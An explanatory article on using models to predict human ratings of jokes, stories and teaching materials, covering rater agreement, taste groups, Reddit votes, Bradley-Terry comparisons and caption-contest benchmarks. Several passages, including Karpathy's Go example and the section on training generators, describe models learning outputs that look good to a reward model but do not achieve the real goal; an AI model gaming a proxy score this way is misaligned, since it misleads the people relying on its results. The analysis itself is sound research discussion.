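# Using models to predict human judgements of humour and quality

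## Why people want a model in place of human raters

A model of human judgement estimates how people would rate an item such as a joke, a short story or a school worksheet. Researchers build one by fitting a model to ratings collected from people, then use its scores where they would otherwise have to ask more people. They do this mostly because human ratings are slow and expensive to gather. Much of what people write can only be tested by asking people, since a program cannot confirm that a joke is funny the way it can check a sum or run a piece of code.

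*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a paper on training language models with rewards, calls a task verifiable when the output can be checked against a definitive right answer, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as they are for creativity or beauty. Jokes and stories are non-verifiable. Textbooks and medical treatments are harder to classify. Whether pupils learned more or patients lived longer is a matter of fact, but measuring it takes a school term or several years, which is too long for someone who has to choose among a hundred drafts this week.

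### The cost of asking people

In *LMAONet*, a Stanford student project on scoring and generating jokes, Simone and Cruz complained that human raters limit how many jokes anyone can evaluate in a short time, and that the results lean towards the raters' own sense of humour. For their check against people, 68 volunteers rated 10 jokes. Having the same volunteers rate all 113,724 jokes in the dataset would have taken more than 7.7 million ratings.

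Testing a textbook requires a class and a period of teaching. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill, 2024) describes the usual method, in which many students take a test before and after a lesson, with different groups using different materials. In Education Next's *Never Judge a Book By Its Cover*, Thomas Kane, an education economist at Harvard, proposed a cheaper approach that compares existing state test results across schools using different textbooks. He estimated that detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations in achievement, for any book with at least a tenth of the market, would require data from roughly 1,800 schools and probably cost less than $2 million a year. Kane regards this as a bargain, and the cost is small when spread over three million pupils. But the method only works for books that hundreds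 of schools already use, so it can't help an author choose between two drafts of a chapter. Such evidence is scarce even for published books. *Choosing Blindly*, by Whitehurst and Chingos, found little research on the effectiveness of most instructional materials.

Treatments can take longest of all to evaluate, and medicine was using quick substitutes for slow outcomes decades before anyone proposed using a language model as one. According to *Accelerated Approval*, a guide for patients from the FDA, the American drug regulator, it can take many years to learn whether a drug changes how a patient survives, feels or functions. Since 1992 the agency has therefore approved some drugs for serious conditions on a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that experts expect to predict the benefit. The standard example is tumour shrinkage, which is used to predict longer life. The manufacturer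 must then confirm the benefit. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a white paper from an American institute that assesses the value of drugs, cites an analysis of the programme from 1992 to 2021 in which half of the approvals converted to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years.

### How a predictor replaces ratings

Suppose someone has 1,000 jokes and wants to know which ones are funny. Tastes differ, so a single listener's reaction is a poor guide, and 30 people rate each joke. That takes 30,000 ratings, or about 83 hours of listening at ten seconds a joke. Alternatively, 30 people could rate each of 100 randomly chosen jokes, and a model could predict the scores of the other 900. This takes 3,000 ratings, or a little over eight hours. If the model is also accurate on the next 1,000 jokes, those need no new ratings.

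The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect the ratings. A *rater* is a person whose judgement of an item goes on record.
2. Fit a *predictor*, which is any learned model that outputs an estimate of what raters would say. Fitting means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its scores for the rated jokes come close to the averages that the raters gave. A careful researcher leaves some of the rated jokes out of this step and tests the predictor on them, since a model can do well on its own training examples simply by memorising them.
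3. Score the new items.

A *reward model* is a predictor that researchers fit to human ratings, or to choices between two items, so that they can use its score to select content or train another model. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities* recounts how Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the idea by imagining a program that learns the board game Go from people's impressions of which positions look better. In his example, researchers would fit the reward model to about 100,000 such comparisons, and the program would then learn to produce positions that look good to people, though these might not win games.

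A *language-model judge* is a general language model prompted in words to grade or compare items. It may have no special training on ratings. He-Yueya and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-3.5 a description of a pupil's skill levels and the lesson the pupil had received, then asked for the probability that the pupil would solve a given test question. They averaged these probabilities across all the questions to predict the pupil's test score. A judge like this could score all 1,000 jokes without any human ratings, but checking whether its scores were right would still require some.

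Most of these systems also depend on a *proxy*, a quantity that someone measures in place of the one they want. Simone and Cruz fitted their predictor to Reddit votes rather than to ratings they had collected themselves. They combined the ratio of upvotes to downvotes with the total number of votes, and sorted the jokes into five tiers from 0 to 4. The votes can misrepresent how funny people find a joke, and the predictor can misjudge the votes. For example, the predictor gave a 4 to a pun about a would-be doctor who lacked the patients, which scored 1 on both the Reddit votes and the 68 volunteers' ratings. Simone and Cruz suggest that the model may not be able to recognise an overused joke.

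### Measuring, selecting and training

How accurate a predictor has to be depends on what people use it for. The least demanding use is measuring the average quality of a set, for instance to find out whether one joke-writing program is funnier than another, because mistakes on individual jokes largely cancel out. If the predictor is typically wrong by one point on each of 900 jokes, and the errors are random, the average is wrong by only about a thirtieth of a point (one divided by the square root of 900). Errors that always run in the same direction do not cancel. For example, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper on learning to recognise expert writing, reports that ready-made language-model judges underrated expert human writing relative to fluent machine prose. If someone used such a judge to compare novelists with a language model, the result would be biased however many stories it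 scored.

Selecting the best items demands more of the predictor, because it has to order the top of the list correctly, and a single badly overrated joke can take first place. The usual method is best-of-*n* selection, which produces *n* candidates and keeps the one the predictor scores highest. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested a version on short fiction. A small language model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair itself, and kept the story that won most often. Even with only two candidates, the kept story beat an ordinary single attempt more than half the time, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. The judge was a stronger language model, GPT-5.2, rather than human readers, so the result doesn't show whether readers would prefer the selected stories.

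The most demanding use is to train a generator, the model that writes the content. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics, the score can come from a function that rewards correct answers, which makes the reward model optional, as the RLHF Book's *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling* explains. No such function exists for jokes, so the predictor has to supply the score. *GPT 2 preference learning* describes an early attempt, in which Gwern fitted a reward function to human ratings of music and poetry and trained GPT-2 against it. Gwern thought the method worked better for the music. Simone and Cruz added a humour term to the training of their joke generator to penalise jokes that scored below a target, but they could not get the training to settle.

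Predicting ratings is harder while a generator is being trained, because the generator keeps changing. In the 1,000-joke example, the 900 unrated jokes come from the same pile as the 100 rated ones and probably resemble them. After hundreds of rounds of training, a generator may write jokes unlike any in the pile, in which case the predictor's accuracy on the original jokes is weak evidence of its accuracy on the new ones.

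### The argument for the shortcut

People who favour predictors over further human ratings rely on an argument with three premises, although few of them set it out in full:

1. A model can learn the judgement from a limited number of ratings.
2. The model stays accurate on the content that selection or training will produce.
3. The approval that the model predicts is the thing people want.

If all of these are true, choosing or training by the predictor's score should give nearly the same result as full human rating, at a fraction of the cost. The premises are independent. A predictor could match listeners' ratings of existing jokes perfectly and be useless on the jokes a generator learns to write when trained on its score. It could be accurate on both and still predict the wrong thing, as when it correctly predicts that teachers will like a worksheet that teaches pupils nothing.

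The main reason to think a model can learn this judgement is that judging seems easier than writing. A reader can often say which of two stories is better without being able to write either. Motwani and colleagues argue that a writer has to search an enormous space of possible texts, whereas a judge only has to assess a finished one, and they think the same holds within a single language model. They define the gap between a model's judging and writing as the expected quality of the story it picks from several of its own, minus the expected quality of a story it writes in one attempt. When they trained a model on its own comparisons, human evaluators preferred the result to the original model 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than the best-of-*n* test because people did the judging. Still, a model that judges well enough to improve a small model's stories may predict poorly what a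 given audience will enjoy.

Some of the researchers who most want to use a predictor assume that it will not stay accurate. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a generator against a predictor only until the expert's own scores stop improving. They then collect fresh expert feedback on what the generator now writes, update the predictor and resume training. In their trials, where a stronger language model played the expert, the best versions of this loop recovered most or all of the achievable improvement with between a third and a twentieth of the expert judgements. They therefore defend a weaker form of the premise, in which the predictor has to be accurate only until the next round of feedback.

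The premise about approval is most plausible for comedy, because the main purpose of a joke is for listeners to find it funny. It is least plausible for medicine. By the FDA's definition, a surrogate endpoint is not itself a measure of clinical benefit, which is why the agency asks for confirmatory trials. Teaching is somewhere in between. He-Yueya and colleagues had one language model write mathematics worksheets to raise the test scores that another predicted. The predictions agreed significantly with human teachers' preferences, although the teachers sometimes could not tell apart worksheets that the model scored differently. No pupils used the worksheets, so the study does not show whether the model or the teachers are right about learning. Karpathy made the general point in August 2024, when he wrote that a chatbot's reward model represents what looks good to people, not what actually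 solves their problem (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### Who makes the case

Much of the demand comes from researchers who train language models. Training on checkable answers has brought quick progress in mathematics and programming, and they want similar progress in other areas. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), contrasts code, which either passes its tests or fails, with writing, which is much harder to judge explicitly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading by written criteria, states that for the vast majority of real-world tasks, no program can verify correctness. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of language-model use is open-ended work such as advice, explanation and creative writing.

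*Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on reward models for stories, calls human evaluation the gold standard but says it is expensive and time-consuming, and that raters often disagree. Reinforcement learning makes the delay worse, because the generator needs scores for new outputs at every step and would have to wait for people to provide them. Ye and Benton discuss "fuzzy" domains, including diplomacy, moral philosophy and AI safety research. They focus on cases where experts can still judge the work well, but few people are qualified or each judgement takes a long time, and a model produces far more than the experts can read. To many people, a model that predicts the judgements looks like the obvious solution. The forum post *Why not train reasoning models with RLHF* asked why laboratories did not simply use a reward model when training their reasoning models, since they had long known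 how to build one, though its writer conceded that some might already be doing so.

The blogger Performative Bafflement hopes for much more than better training. He or she complains that institutions run on simple numbers, such as pass rates or income, and that chasing these numbers destroys whatever they leave out. Expert judgement would be better, but experts take years to train, cost a lot and cannot be everywhere. The blogger argues that language models have now made expert judgement cheap enough to use on anything. A university could assess its philosophy department by having a model read students' writing from before and after the course and judge whether they had begun to think more broadly. Institutions could set similarly rich goals for teaching, medical care and managing staff. The blogger answers the objection that such judgements are opaque by saying that real expertise is opaque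 too, and that a model can at least explain its judgements as often as needed.

The complaint about simple numbers is serious, and a good predictor of expert opinion would partly answer it. But the blogger assumes from personal experience that the model is accurate, and does not consider how students' essays would change once students knew which model was reading them. In the comments, a reader with experience of legal work argued that people often distrust experts because they have opposed interests in what the experts decide, and that better judgement does not remove this opposition. In the reader's example, both sides of a contract negotiation passed every draft through the same language model, and a deal that should have taken half an hour took ten hours. A predictor would not obviously help there, because the two sides would rate the same draft differently and neither could use their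 average rating to decide whether to sign.

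## How far people agree about what is funny or good

Researchers must decide whose judgement a model should learn before they can test whether it can learn that judgement from ratings. The question "How funny is this joke?" may refer to one person's reaction, the average reaction of a group, or the verdict of an expert such as a comedy editor. If an accountant loves a joke about tax law that bores everyone else in the room, a model that perfectly predicts the room's average reaction will be wrong about the accountant.

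Some researchers ask raters to guess how other people would react instead of giving their own reaction. Hossain, Krumm and Gamon (2019), in *President Vows to Cut &lt;Taxes&gt; Hair*, collected news headlines in which someone had replaced a word to make them funny. They told their judges to put aside their own views and grade a headline as funny if they believed a large audience would find it so. A model fitted to these grades therefore learns to predict the judges' guesses about an audience.

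### Agreement and the ceiling

Five judges graded each of the 15,095 edited headlines from 0 (not funny) to 3 (funny). To measure how far the judges agreed, Hossain and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For numerical grades it is:

alpha = 1 − (average squared difference between two grades of the same headline) ÷ (average squared difference between any two grades)

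The result was 0.20. By this measure, two judges grading the same headline differed 80% as much as two grades drawn at random from the whole collection.

This was the case even though the researchers chose the judges carefully. Candidates first graded 20 test headlines, and only the 60% whose grades came close to those of the researchers' own group could continue. The successful candidates had an alpha of 0.64 on that test. But the researchers had written the test so that some of the edits were funny and others weren't, which makes agreement easier, and everyone who passed had roughly matched the same set of grades. Alpha also rose to 0.66 when the researchers kept only the funniest and least funny tenths of the full collection. Some of that increase is automatic, because the least funny tenth had average grades of 0.2 or below, which means at least four of the five judges gave each headline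 a zero.

Low agreement limits how well any predictor can appear to do. Suppose each headline has a true average, the mean grade it would get if every possible judge rated it. One judge's grade is the true average plus that judge's own deviation. Let *r* be the share of the variation in single grades that comes from differences between the true averages. If the deviations are independent of one another, alpha is an estimate of *r*, so *r* is about 0.2 for the headlines.

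Taking the mean of *k* judges' grades divides the variance of the deviations by *k* and leaves the true averages as they were. The *reliability* of the mean, which is the share of its variation that comes from the true averages, is therefore:

reliability = r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

A predictor that knew every true average exactly would correlate with the recorded means at the square root of this number. That is the *ceiling*, the highest agreement with the recorded ratings that any predictor of the average could expect to reach. With *r* = 0.2, it rises as follows:

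| Ratings per item | Reliability of the mean | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The ceiling affects how a predictor's results should be interpreted. If a model's scores correlate at 0.60 with the average of five judges, dividing by the ceiling of 0.75 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.80 with the true averages. The same model would have scored about 0.36 with one grade per headline and about 0.76 with thirty. Comparing predictors across datasets is therefore misleading unless the comparison allows for how many people rated each item and how much they agreed.

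For the same reason, a model can predict a group's average grades better than a person can without being especially accurate. Under these assumptions, one new judge's grades would correlate at only 0.33 with the average of five others, because the new judge's deviations add to theirs.

More ratings help, but detecting small differences in quality takes a great many. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined large collections of human choices between the outputs of language models and found that most comparisons had small margins, which would take far more judgements to detect than researchers usually collect. For example, if 60% of people prefer one joke to another, about 100 independent choices give a margin of error of ten percentage points, just enough to tell the result from an even split. If 52% prefer it, the same certainty takes about 2,400 choices.

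### Noise and differences in taste

The reliability formula treats every deviation from the average as error, but people deviate for different reasons. A judge who is tired, misreads the headline or hesitates between a 1 and a 2 might give a different grade tomorrow, while one who dislikes dark humour will still dislike it. Adding raters reduces the effect of both kinds of deviation on an estimate of the group's average. However, the dislike of dark humour is useful information for someone who wants to make that particular judge laugh.

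Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the variation in single grades comes from differences that all judges recognise, 30% from lasting personal tastes and 50% from passing moods and mistakes. A predictor that gives each joke one score for everybody can reach a correlation of at most 0.45 with single grades. A predictor that also accounted for each person's tastes could reach 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Alpha would be 0.2 in both cases, so a low alpha does not show that individuals are unpredictable.

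The obvious way to tell noise from taste is to have the same person rate the same item twice, but this works less well for jokes than for most things because the second hearing has no surprise. The alternative is to look for patterns in the deviations, which requires knowing who gave which grade, and the headline data do not record that. Docekal, Fajcik and colleagues (2020) built a predictor from these data. In *JokeMeter at SemEval-2020 Task 7*, they pointed out that if one judge likes dark humour and the others don't, the model will learn that an excellent dark joke is not funny. They concluded that they were really searching for the most common kind of humour. For example, a headline with grades of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 averages 0.6 and ranks below one that all five judges found slightly funny.

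Where researchers do know who gave each rating, the disagreements often look systematic. Mittal, Jeevan and colleagues, in *So You Think You're Funny?*, asked three annotators to rate clips of stand-up comedy by how much the audience laughed, ignoring their own amusement. Alpha was 0.63, far higher than for the headlines, but the collection also included 128 clips from TED talks as unfunny examples, which were probably easy to agree on. The two men agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.93 on a related measure), but less with the woman (0.64 and 0.61). After examining the large disagreements, the researchers suspected that annotators had sometimes judged the content despite their instructions. The woman had consistently given lower scores to clips with material such as jokes insensitive to women. Three annotators are too few to tell whether this reflects a difference between men and women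 or between these particular people, but it doesn't look like random error.

Better evidence comes from *Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019), a study of words that people find funny in themselves. The researchers sorted raters into five groups using only their ratings of a small number of words, then compared the groups' ages and genders. To test whether the differences could be due to chance, they shuffled the raters into random groups of the same sizes ten million times. Two of the five groups differed significantly in age and two in gender. At least part of the disagreement therefore reflected taste, since random noise in the ratings would not have sorted people by age.

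### Taste groups in a Japanese joke game

In the Japanese game Oogiri, players write witty responses to a prompt. In *Who Laughs with Whom?*, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2026) used votes from an Oogiri website to study differences in taste and to find out whose taste language models share. Visitors to the site can cast up to three votes on each prompt. After dropping people who cast fewer than 100 votes and responses that received fewer than three, the researchers had 57,751 votes by 276 people on 14,389 responses.

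They represented each voter by the responses that person had voted for, giving less weight to responses that were popular overall, and used a standard clustering method to sort the voters into seven groups. To work out what each group liked, they described every response by features such as its length, whether it contained dialogue, and which of 11 comic strategies it used. A language model, GPT-5.1, assigned the strategies, and human checkers judged 85.5% of its labels correct. Whenever one response got more votes than another, they counted each feature found only in the winner as having beaten each feature found only in the loser.

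From these contests the researchers estimated a strength θ for each feature, using the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which

P(feature *a* beats feature *b*) = exp(θₐ) ÷ (exp(θₐ) + exp(θ_b))

In one group, for example, self-deprecating jokes had a strength of +0.61 and repeating a name from the prompt had a strength of −0.27. The model therefore predicts a 71% chance that a self-deprecating joke would beat a repeated name.

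Self-mockery had a strength of −0.61 in another group, making it one of that group's least favourite features. Internet slang ranged from +0.65 in one group to −0.60 in another. Most groups shared some tastes, including a liking for wordplay and medium-length responses. Correlations between the groups' feature strengths ranged from 0.41 for a pair with similar tastes to −0.39 for a pair with largely opposed tastes.

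The researchers also had three language models choose the funniest response to each of 897 prompts, from an average of about 16 candidates, and estimated feature strengths from their choices. These strengths correlated negatively with those for all voters together (−0.22 for GPT-5.1, −0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.36 for Gemini 3 Pro). But they correlated positively with those for one group of voters, which liked dialogue and responses of several sentences (0.57 for GPT-5.1, 0.52 for Claude and 0.39 for Gemini). The models' preferences therefore resembled those of some voters, which a comparison with the whole population alone would not have shown.

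The groups overlap heavily. Their silhouette score, which measures how well clusters separate and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.025. Murakami and colleagues acknowledge that people vote on only some of the prompts, so two voters may be in the same group partly because they took part in the same rounds. The correlations concern general features of jokes, so a model could match a group on these features and still often choose different jokes. The results also come from the site's most active voters, who may not share the tastes of people who rarely vote. The study gives good reason to doubt that a single score can represent everyone, but weaker evidence that Oogiri fans fall into seven types.

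Giving a model a persona sometimes changed its judgements. When the researchers told Gemini to respond as a 45-year-old woman, its correlation with the dialogue-loving group rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The effect was weaker for the other two models, and the ages of the voters in that group are unknown. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, a study of cartoon captions, persona prompts meant to imitate subgroups made little difference, while further training on the crowd's preferences worked well. A persona is therefore a doubtful substitute for ratings from the people it is meant to represent.

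### Friends and algorithms

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared people with a recommender system, an algorithm that predicts one person's ratings from those of many others. The algorithm predicted what a person would find funny better than strangers did, and better than friends and family, who should be good at this if tastes differ between people but are stable over time.

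The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one of the team's experiments in a column for Valley News (2016). It involved 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Each person rated 12 jokes, saw four of their partner's ratings, and predicted the other eight. The algorithm also used four ratings, but it could draw on 454 people's ratings of the same jokes. The visitors predicted fairly well, and the algorithm did better. In a study with 75 pairs and 33 jokes, the algorithm correctly picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time and humans did so 57% of the time, according to a Forbes article quoted in *It's No Joke*.

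Recommenders of this kind depend on people's tastes overlapping. *Eigentaste*, a paper on an algorithm for recommending jokes, explicitly assumes that two people who rate some items similarly will rate other items similarly too. The paper's comparison of algorithms used data from Jester, a joke-recommending website with about 2.5 million ratings from 57,000 users, or roughly 44 each. With so many ratings, an algorithm can find people who reacted to jokes much as a new user did and recommend what else they liked. A friend has usually seen only a few people react to any given joke, and may not know which jokes are popular with everybody.

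But an algorithm like this only works on jokes that other people have already rated. A website can use it to choose which of its existing jokes to show a visitor, but not to judge a new one. Replacing human raters altogether requires a predictor that works from the text of the joke, which is a harder problem. Yeomans and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to rely on the recommender even though it was more accurate, partly because they believed they understood human recommendations better.

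### How the setting changes ratings

The same person can rate the same item differently depending on what they have already seen. As the headline project went on, the editors reused the same tricks and a small set of words. Judges were no longer surprised by edits they had already seen, and they graded fewer headlines as funny. Hossain and colleagues responded by bringing in new editors and judges and by removing judges who repeatedly gave much lower grades than the rest. Removing them probably raised agreement, but if some of those judges had unusual tastes, it also narrowed the audience that the grades represent.

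Other people's opinions can also affect ratings. According to *Oogiri-Master* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025), existing humour datasets let raters see signs of an item's popularity while rating it. Reddit votes, which Simone and Cruz used to train their joke predictor, have a similar weakness, since a joke that gets early votes may reach more readers. This influence also undermines the ceiling calculation. If thirty raters all see that a joke is popular and rate it higher as a result, their deviations from their private opinions are no longer independent. Their agreement rises, so the formula gives the average a high reliability even though it partly measures popularity.

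Readers' judgements of a story may depend on who they think wrote it. A study covered in Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) found machine storytelling more engaging, even though people wanted to prefer human storytelling. An experimenter can separate the effect of the supposed author from that of the text by randomly assigning readers to two groups, giving both the same story, and telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did. Any difference between the groups' average ratings beyond chance must then come from the label.

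A model given only the text has to predict the same score whether or not readers see the author's name. If it was trained on ratings made without the name, it may mispredict the ratings of readers who see it. Anyone collecting ratings therefore has to choose the setting as well as the raters, and the safest choice is the setting in which the audience will encounter the finished work.

### Whose judgement to predict

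A model trained on one audience's judgements may do little better than guessing on another's. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained a model on Reddit votes that picked the preferred joke of a pair 83% of the time on Reddit. It scored only 52% on judgements from paid assessors and 51% on those from visitors to a joke-comparison website, where guessing would score 50%. The collections differed in their jokes as well as their raters, so differences in taste may not explain the whole drop. Some preferences did carry over, since a model trained on the paid assessors' judgements scored 72% on the Reddit jokes.

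Tikhonov and Ivanov suggest treating each recorded preference as a sample from a range of possible reactions, since no joke has one correct rating. Suppose everyone gives one joke 2 out of 4, while half the audience gives another joke 4 and the other half gives it 0. Both jokes average 2, but the range of reactions matters when choosing between them. A website that knows its visitors' tastes should show the second joke to the half who love it. A wedding speaker, who has to tell everyone the same joke, may prefer the first.

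When the crowd and the experts disagree, whose judgement to use as the target depends on the expert's job. A comedy editor who picks material for a show is predicting what the audience will enjoy, and if the audience doesn't laugh, the editor was wrong. The crowd's reaction is then the right target, provided the show is meant for that crowd. The caption study compared experts with a model in much this way, and the model trained on crowd preferences matched the experts, ranking captions with 82.4% accuracy.

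The case for using experts is stronger when they can notice something that the crowd would care about but misses. An editor recognises a stolen joke, and a mathematics teacher spots the worksheet that explains fractions wrongly. Asking more untrained readers would not help if they all overlook the same error. But experts have tastes of their own, and one expert's verdict is a single rating with the same kind of uncertainty as anyone else's. If single experts had a reliability of 0.5, the average of three would be as reliable as the average of twelve raters from a crowd with a reliability of 0.2. The experts' average would still estimate what experts think, so a comedian who wanted to please a general audience would do better to use the crowd's.

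## Predicting which jokes people will find funny

A predictor's accuracy on jokes depends at least as much on which jokes it has to tell apart as on how researchers built it.

### Fitting a score to votes

The cheapest ratings are votes that people have already cast, such as upvotes on Reddit. One simple way to turn them into a humour score is

score = log(upvotes + 1)

Researchers score each joke by adding 1 to its number of upvotes and taking the logarithm. The logarithm stops a few very popular jokes from dominating the fit, because going from 10 upvotes to 100 raises the score about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Adding 1 gives a joke with no upvotes a score of zero. They then fit a regression model to predict the score from the joke's text, minimising the average squared error.

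The trouble is that upvotes mix how funny a joke is with how many people saw it:

upvotes = viewers × share of viewers who upvote

Suppose 10,000 people see one joke and 5% of them upvote it, while 500 people see another and 20% upvote it. The first gets 500 upvotes and a score of 6.2 (using natural logarithms). The second gets 100 upvotes and a score of 4.6, although its viewers were four times as likely to upvote it. A joke about the day's news may attract more viewers because of its subject, and the model then learns to predict how many people will see a joke as well as how funny they will find it. If the number of viewers were unrelated to the text, it would only add noise to the scores.

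Tikhonov and Ivanov say that visibility and timing make Reddit votes noisy. *Cards Against AI* (Ofer and Shahaf, 2022) describes upvotes without view counts as weak labels. The ratio of upvotes to downvotes, which Simone and Cruz included in their score, depends less on exposure but is unreliable for jokes with only a few votes.

### Learning from comparisons

Another approach is to ask people which of two jokes is funnier. This avoids the problem that one person's 2 out of 4 may be another's 3. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each joke a score *s* and assumes that

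P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two jokes with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. This follows from rearranging the formula that Murakami and colleagues applied to features of Oogiri responses, and using whole jokes in place of features.

For example, suppose 40 people compare jokes A and B, and 30 of them choose A. The odds are 3 to 1, so the model sets the difference between the jokes' scores to the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Another 40 people compare B with C, and 24 choose B. Those odds are 1.5 to 1, which gives a difference of 0.41. Nobody has compared A with C, but the two differences add up to 1.50, so the model predicts that 82% of people would choose A over C. Only differences matter, so a researcher can set C's score to 0, which puts B at 0.41 and A at 1.50.

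The prediction assumes that jokes A, B and C all lie on a single scale. A crowd made up of groups with different tastes can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent those preferences.

The method above can only score jokes that people have already compared. To score new jokes, researchers train a model to compute *s* from a joke's text. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the joke people chose. The penalty is 0.29 if that probability was 75% and 1.39 if it was 25%. Training lowers the total penalty by raising the scores of chosen jokes relative to rejected ones. Most reward models for chatbots are trained this way.

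Tikhonov and Ivanov built a comparison model whose workings people can read. They showed a language model pairs of jokes that people had compared and asked for seven to ten short descriptions of how the two differed. They grouped several thousand of these descriptions and removed duplicates until 17 features were left, such as wordplay, dark humour and a clear punchline. For each new pair, a language model judges which joke has more of each feature, and a regression weighs these judgements to predict the winner. They compared this with a version that scored each joke separately, and with a language model that they simply asked which joke was better:

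| Whose preferences | Asked which is better | Jokes scored separately | Jokes compared by feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit voters | 41% | 63% | 83% |
| Paid assessors | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| Visitors to a joke-comparison site | 37% | 45% | 77% |

Guessing would score 50%. On all three collections, comparing the jokes side by side worked better than scoring them separately, but it takes more work, since 50 candidate jokes form 1,225 pairs. Tikhonov and Ivanov reduce this work by comparing only selected pairs.

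The low scores in the column for the plain question are hard to interpret. Reversing the language model's choices would have matched the paid assessors 68% of the time, more often than the trained model did. Either the language model's choices tended to be the opposite of the assessors', or some detail of the test, such as counting answers that named no winner as mistakes, lowered the scores. Either way, the scores are a poor guide to how well a prompted judge can do. Results on cartoon captions, where several research groups have used the same material, are more informative.

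### The New Yorker caption contest

Each week the New Yorker prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions, from which the editors choose three finalists. Visitors to a website have also rated the captions for many of the contests as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. Every caption in a contest is for the same picture, which removes much of the variation in subject matter that complicates Reddit votes. Shahaf, Horvitz and Mankoff used pairs of captions from the contest to study humour as early as 2015. Mankoff was the magazine's chief cartoon editor and had created the contest.

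*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to 704 cartoons. Its ranking test had about 2,600 pairs, each with a favoured caption and another from the same contest. For a cartoon of people with enormous coffee mugs, the model had to pick the finalist "Can you please pass the cow?" over "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous". The researchers first filtered out captions that were easy to recognise as poor. They scored the crowd's favourites separately from the editors' picks. Three people, two of them from the research team, each tried 100 pairs.

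On the crowd's favourites, GPT-4 (the May 2023 version) was right 73.3% of the time and the three people 83.7%. On the editors' picks, a version of the older GPT-3 trained on contest data scored 69.8%, and the people only 64.6%. The model's advantage probably has little to do with understanding the cartoons. Finalists apparently have a recognisable style, since a smaller model given only the captions scored 64.5% on the editors' picks, almost the same as the people, who had also seen the cartoons.

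In 2024 Zhang and colleagues released a larger collection of crowd ratings, which let researchers choose captions by their exact rank. The test that became standard pairs a caption from the crowd's top ten with one from ranks 1,000 to 1,009. Variants of GPT-4 scored about 67% to 70% on it.

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) used 379 of these contests, with 279 for training and 100 for testing. The researchers corrected the written descriptions of the cartoons, had a reasoning model (OpenAI's o1-preview) explain why each caption might be funny, and then trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs. Half of these pairs were of the standard kind. The other half matched captions ranked 30 to 39 with captions ranked 300 to 309, which are much closer in quality. The results were:

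| Judge | Ranks 1–10 against 1,000–1,009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, trained without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, trained with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the crowd's choices. Correcting the descriptions raised the trained model's accuracy by only about one point, and the explanations added three. The ability to explain a joke seems largely separate from the ability to predict whether people will find it funny. A humour expert found that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke, but the related model o1 picked the crowd's favourite only 69% of the time.

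The experts were well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts from the world of the contest. The trained model beat their average but not the best of them, Mankoff. This comparison is weaker than it looks in the table, because the experts judged only 50 cartoons, with one pair of each kind per cartoon, so the majority vote has a standard error of more than five percentage points. The experts were also asked to select the funnier caption, whereas the model had learned to predict the crowd. An expert whose taste differed from the crowd's was therefore marked wrong, even if they knew what the crowd would like. The experts agreed with one another on 77% of the easier pairs, about as often as they agreed with the crowd. The study shows that a trained model can predict this crowd about as well as experts' own tastes do, but not how well the experts would have done if they had been trying to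 predict the crowd.

### Choosing one caption from ten

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) made the test look far harder by offering ten captions at once. One comes from the crowd's top ten and the other nine from ranks 1,000 to 1,009. There are 200 questions, and guessing would score 10%. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, scored 23%.

This result reflects about the same ability as 67% on pairs. If a judge's impression of each caption is its true quality plus an independent random error that follows a bell curve, a judge who picks the better caption from 67% of pairs will pick the best of ten about 23% of the time, because an error in favour of any of the nine weaker captions can put it first. By the same calculation, a judge who is right on 82% of pairs, like the trained GPT-4o, would pick the best of ten about 45% of the time. Best-of-*n* selection has the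 same problem, since every extra candidate is another chance for a mediocre joke to come first.

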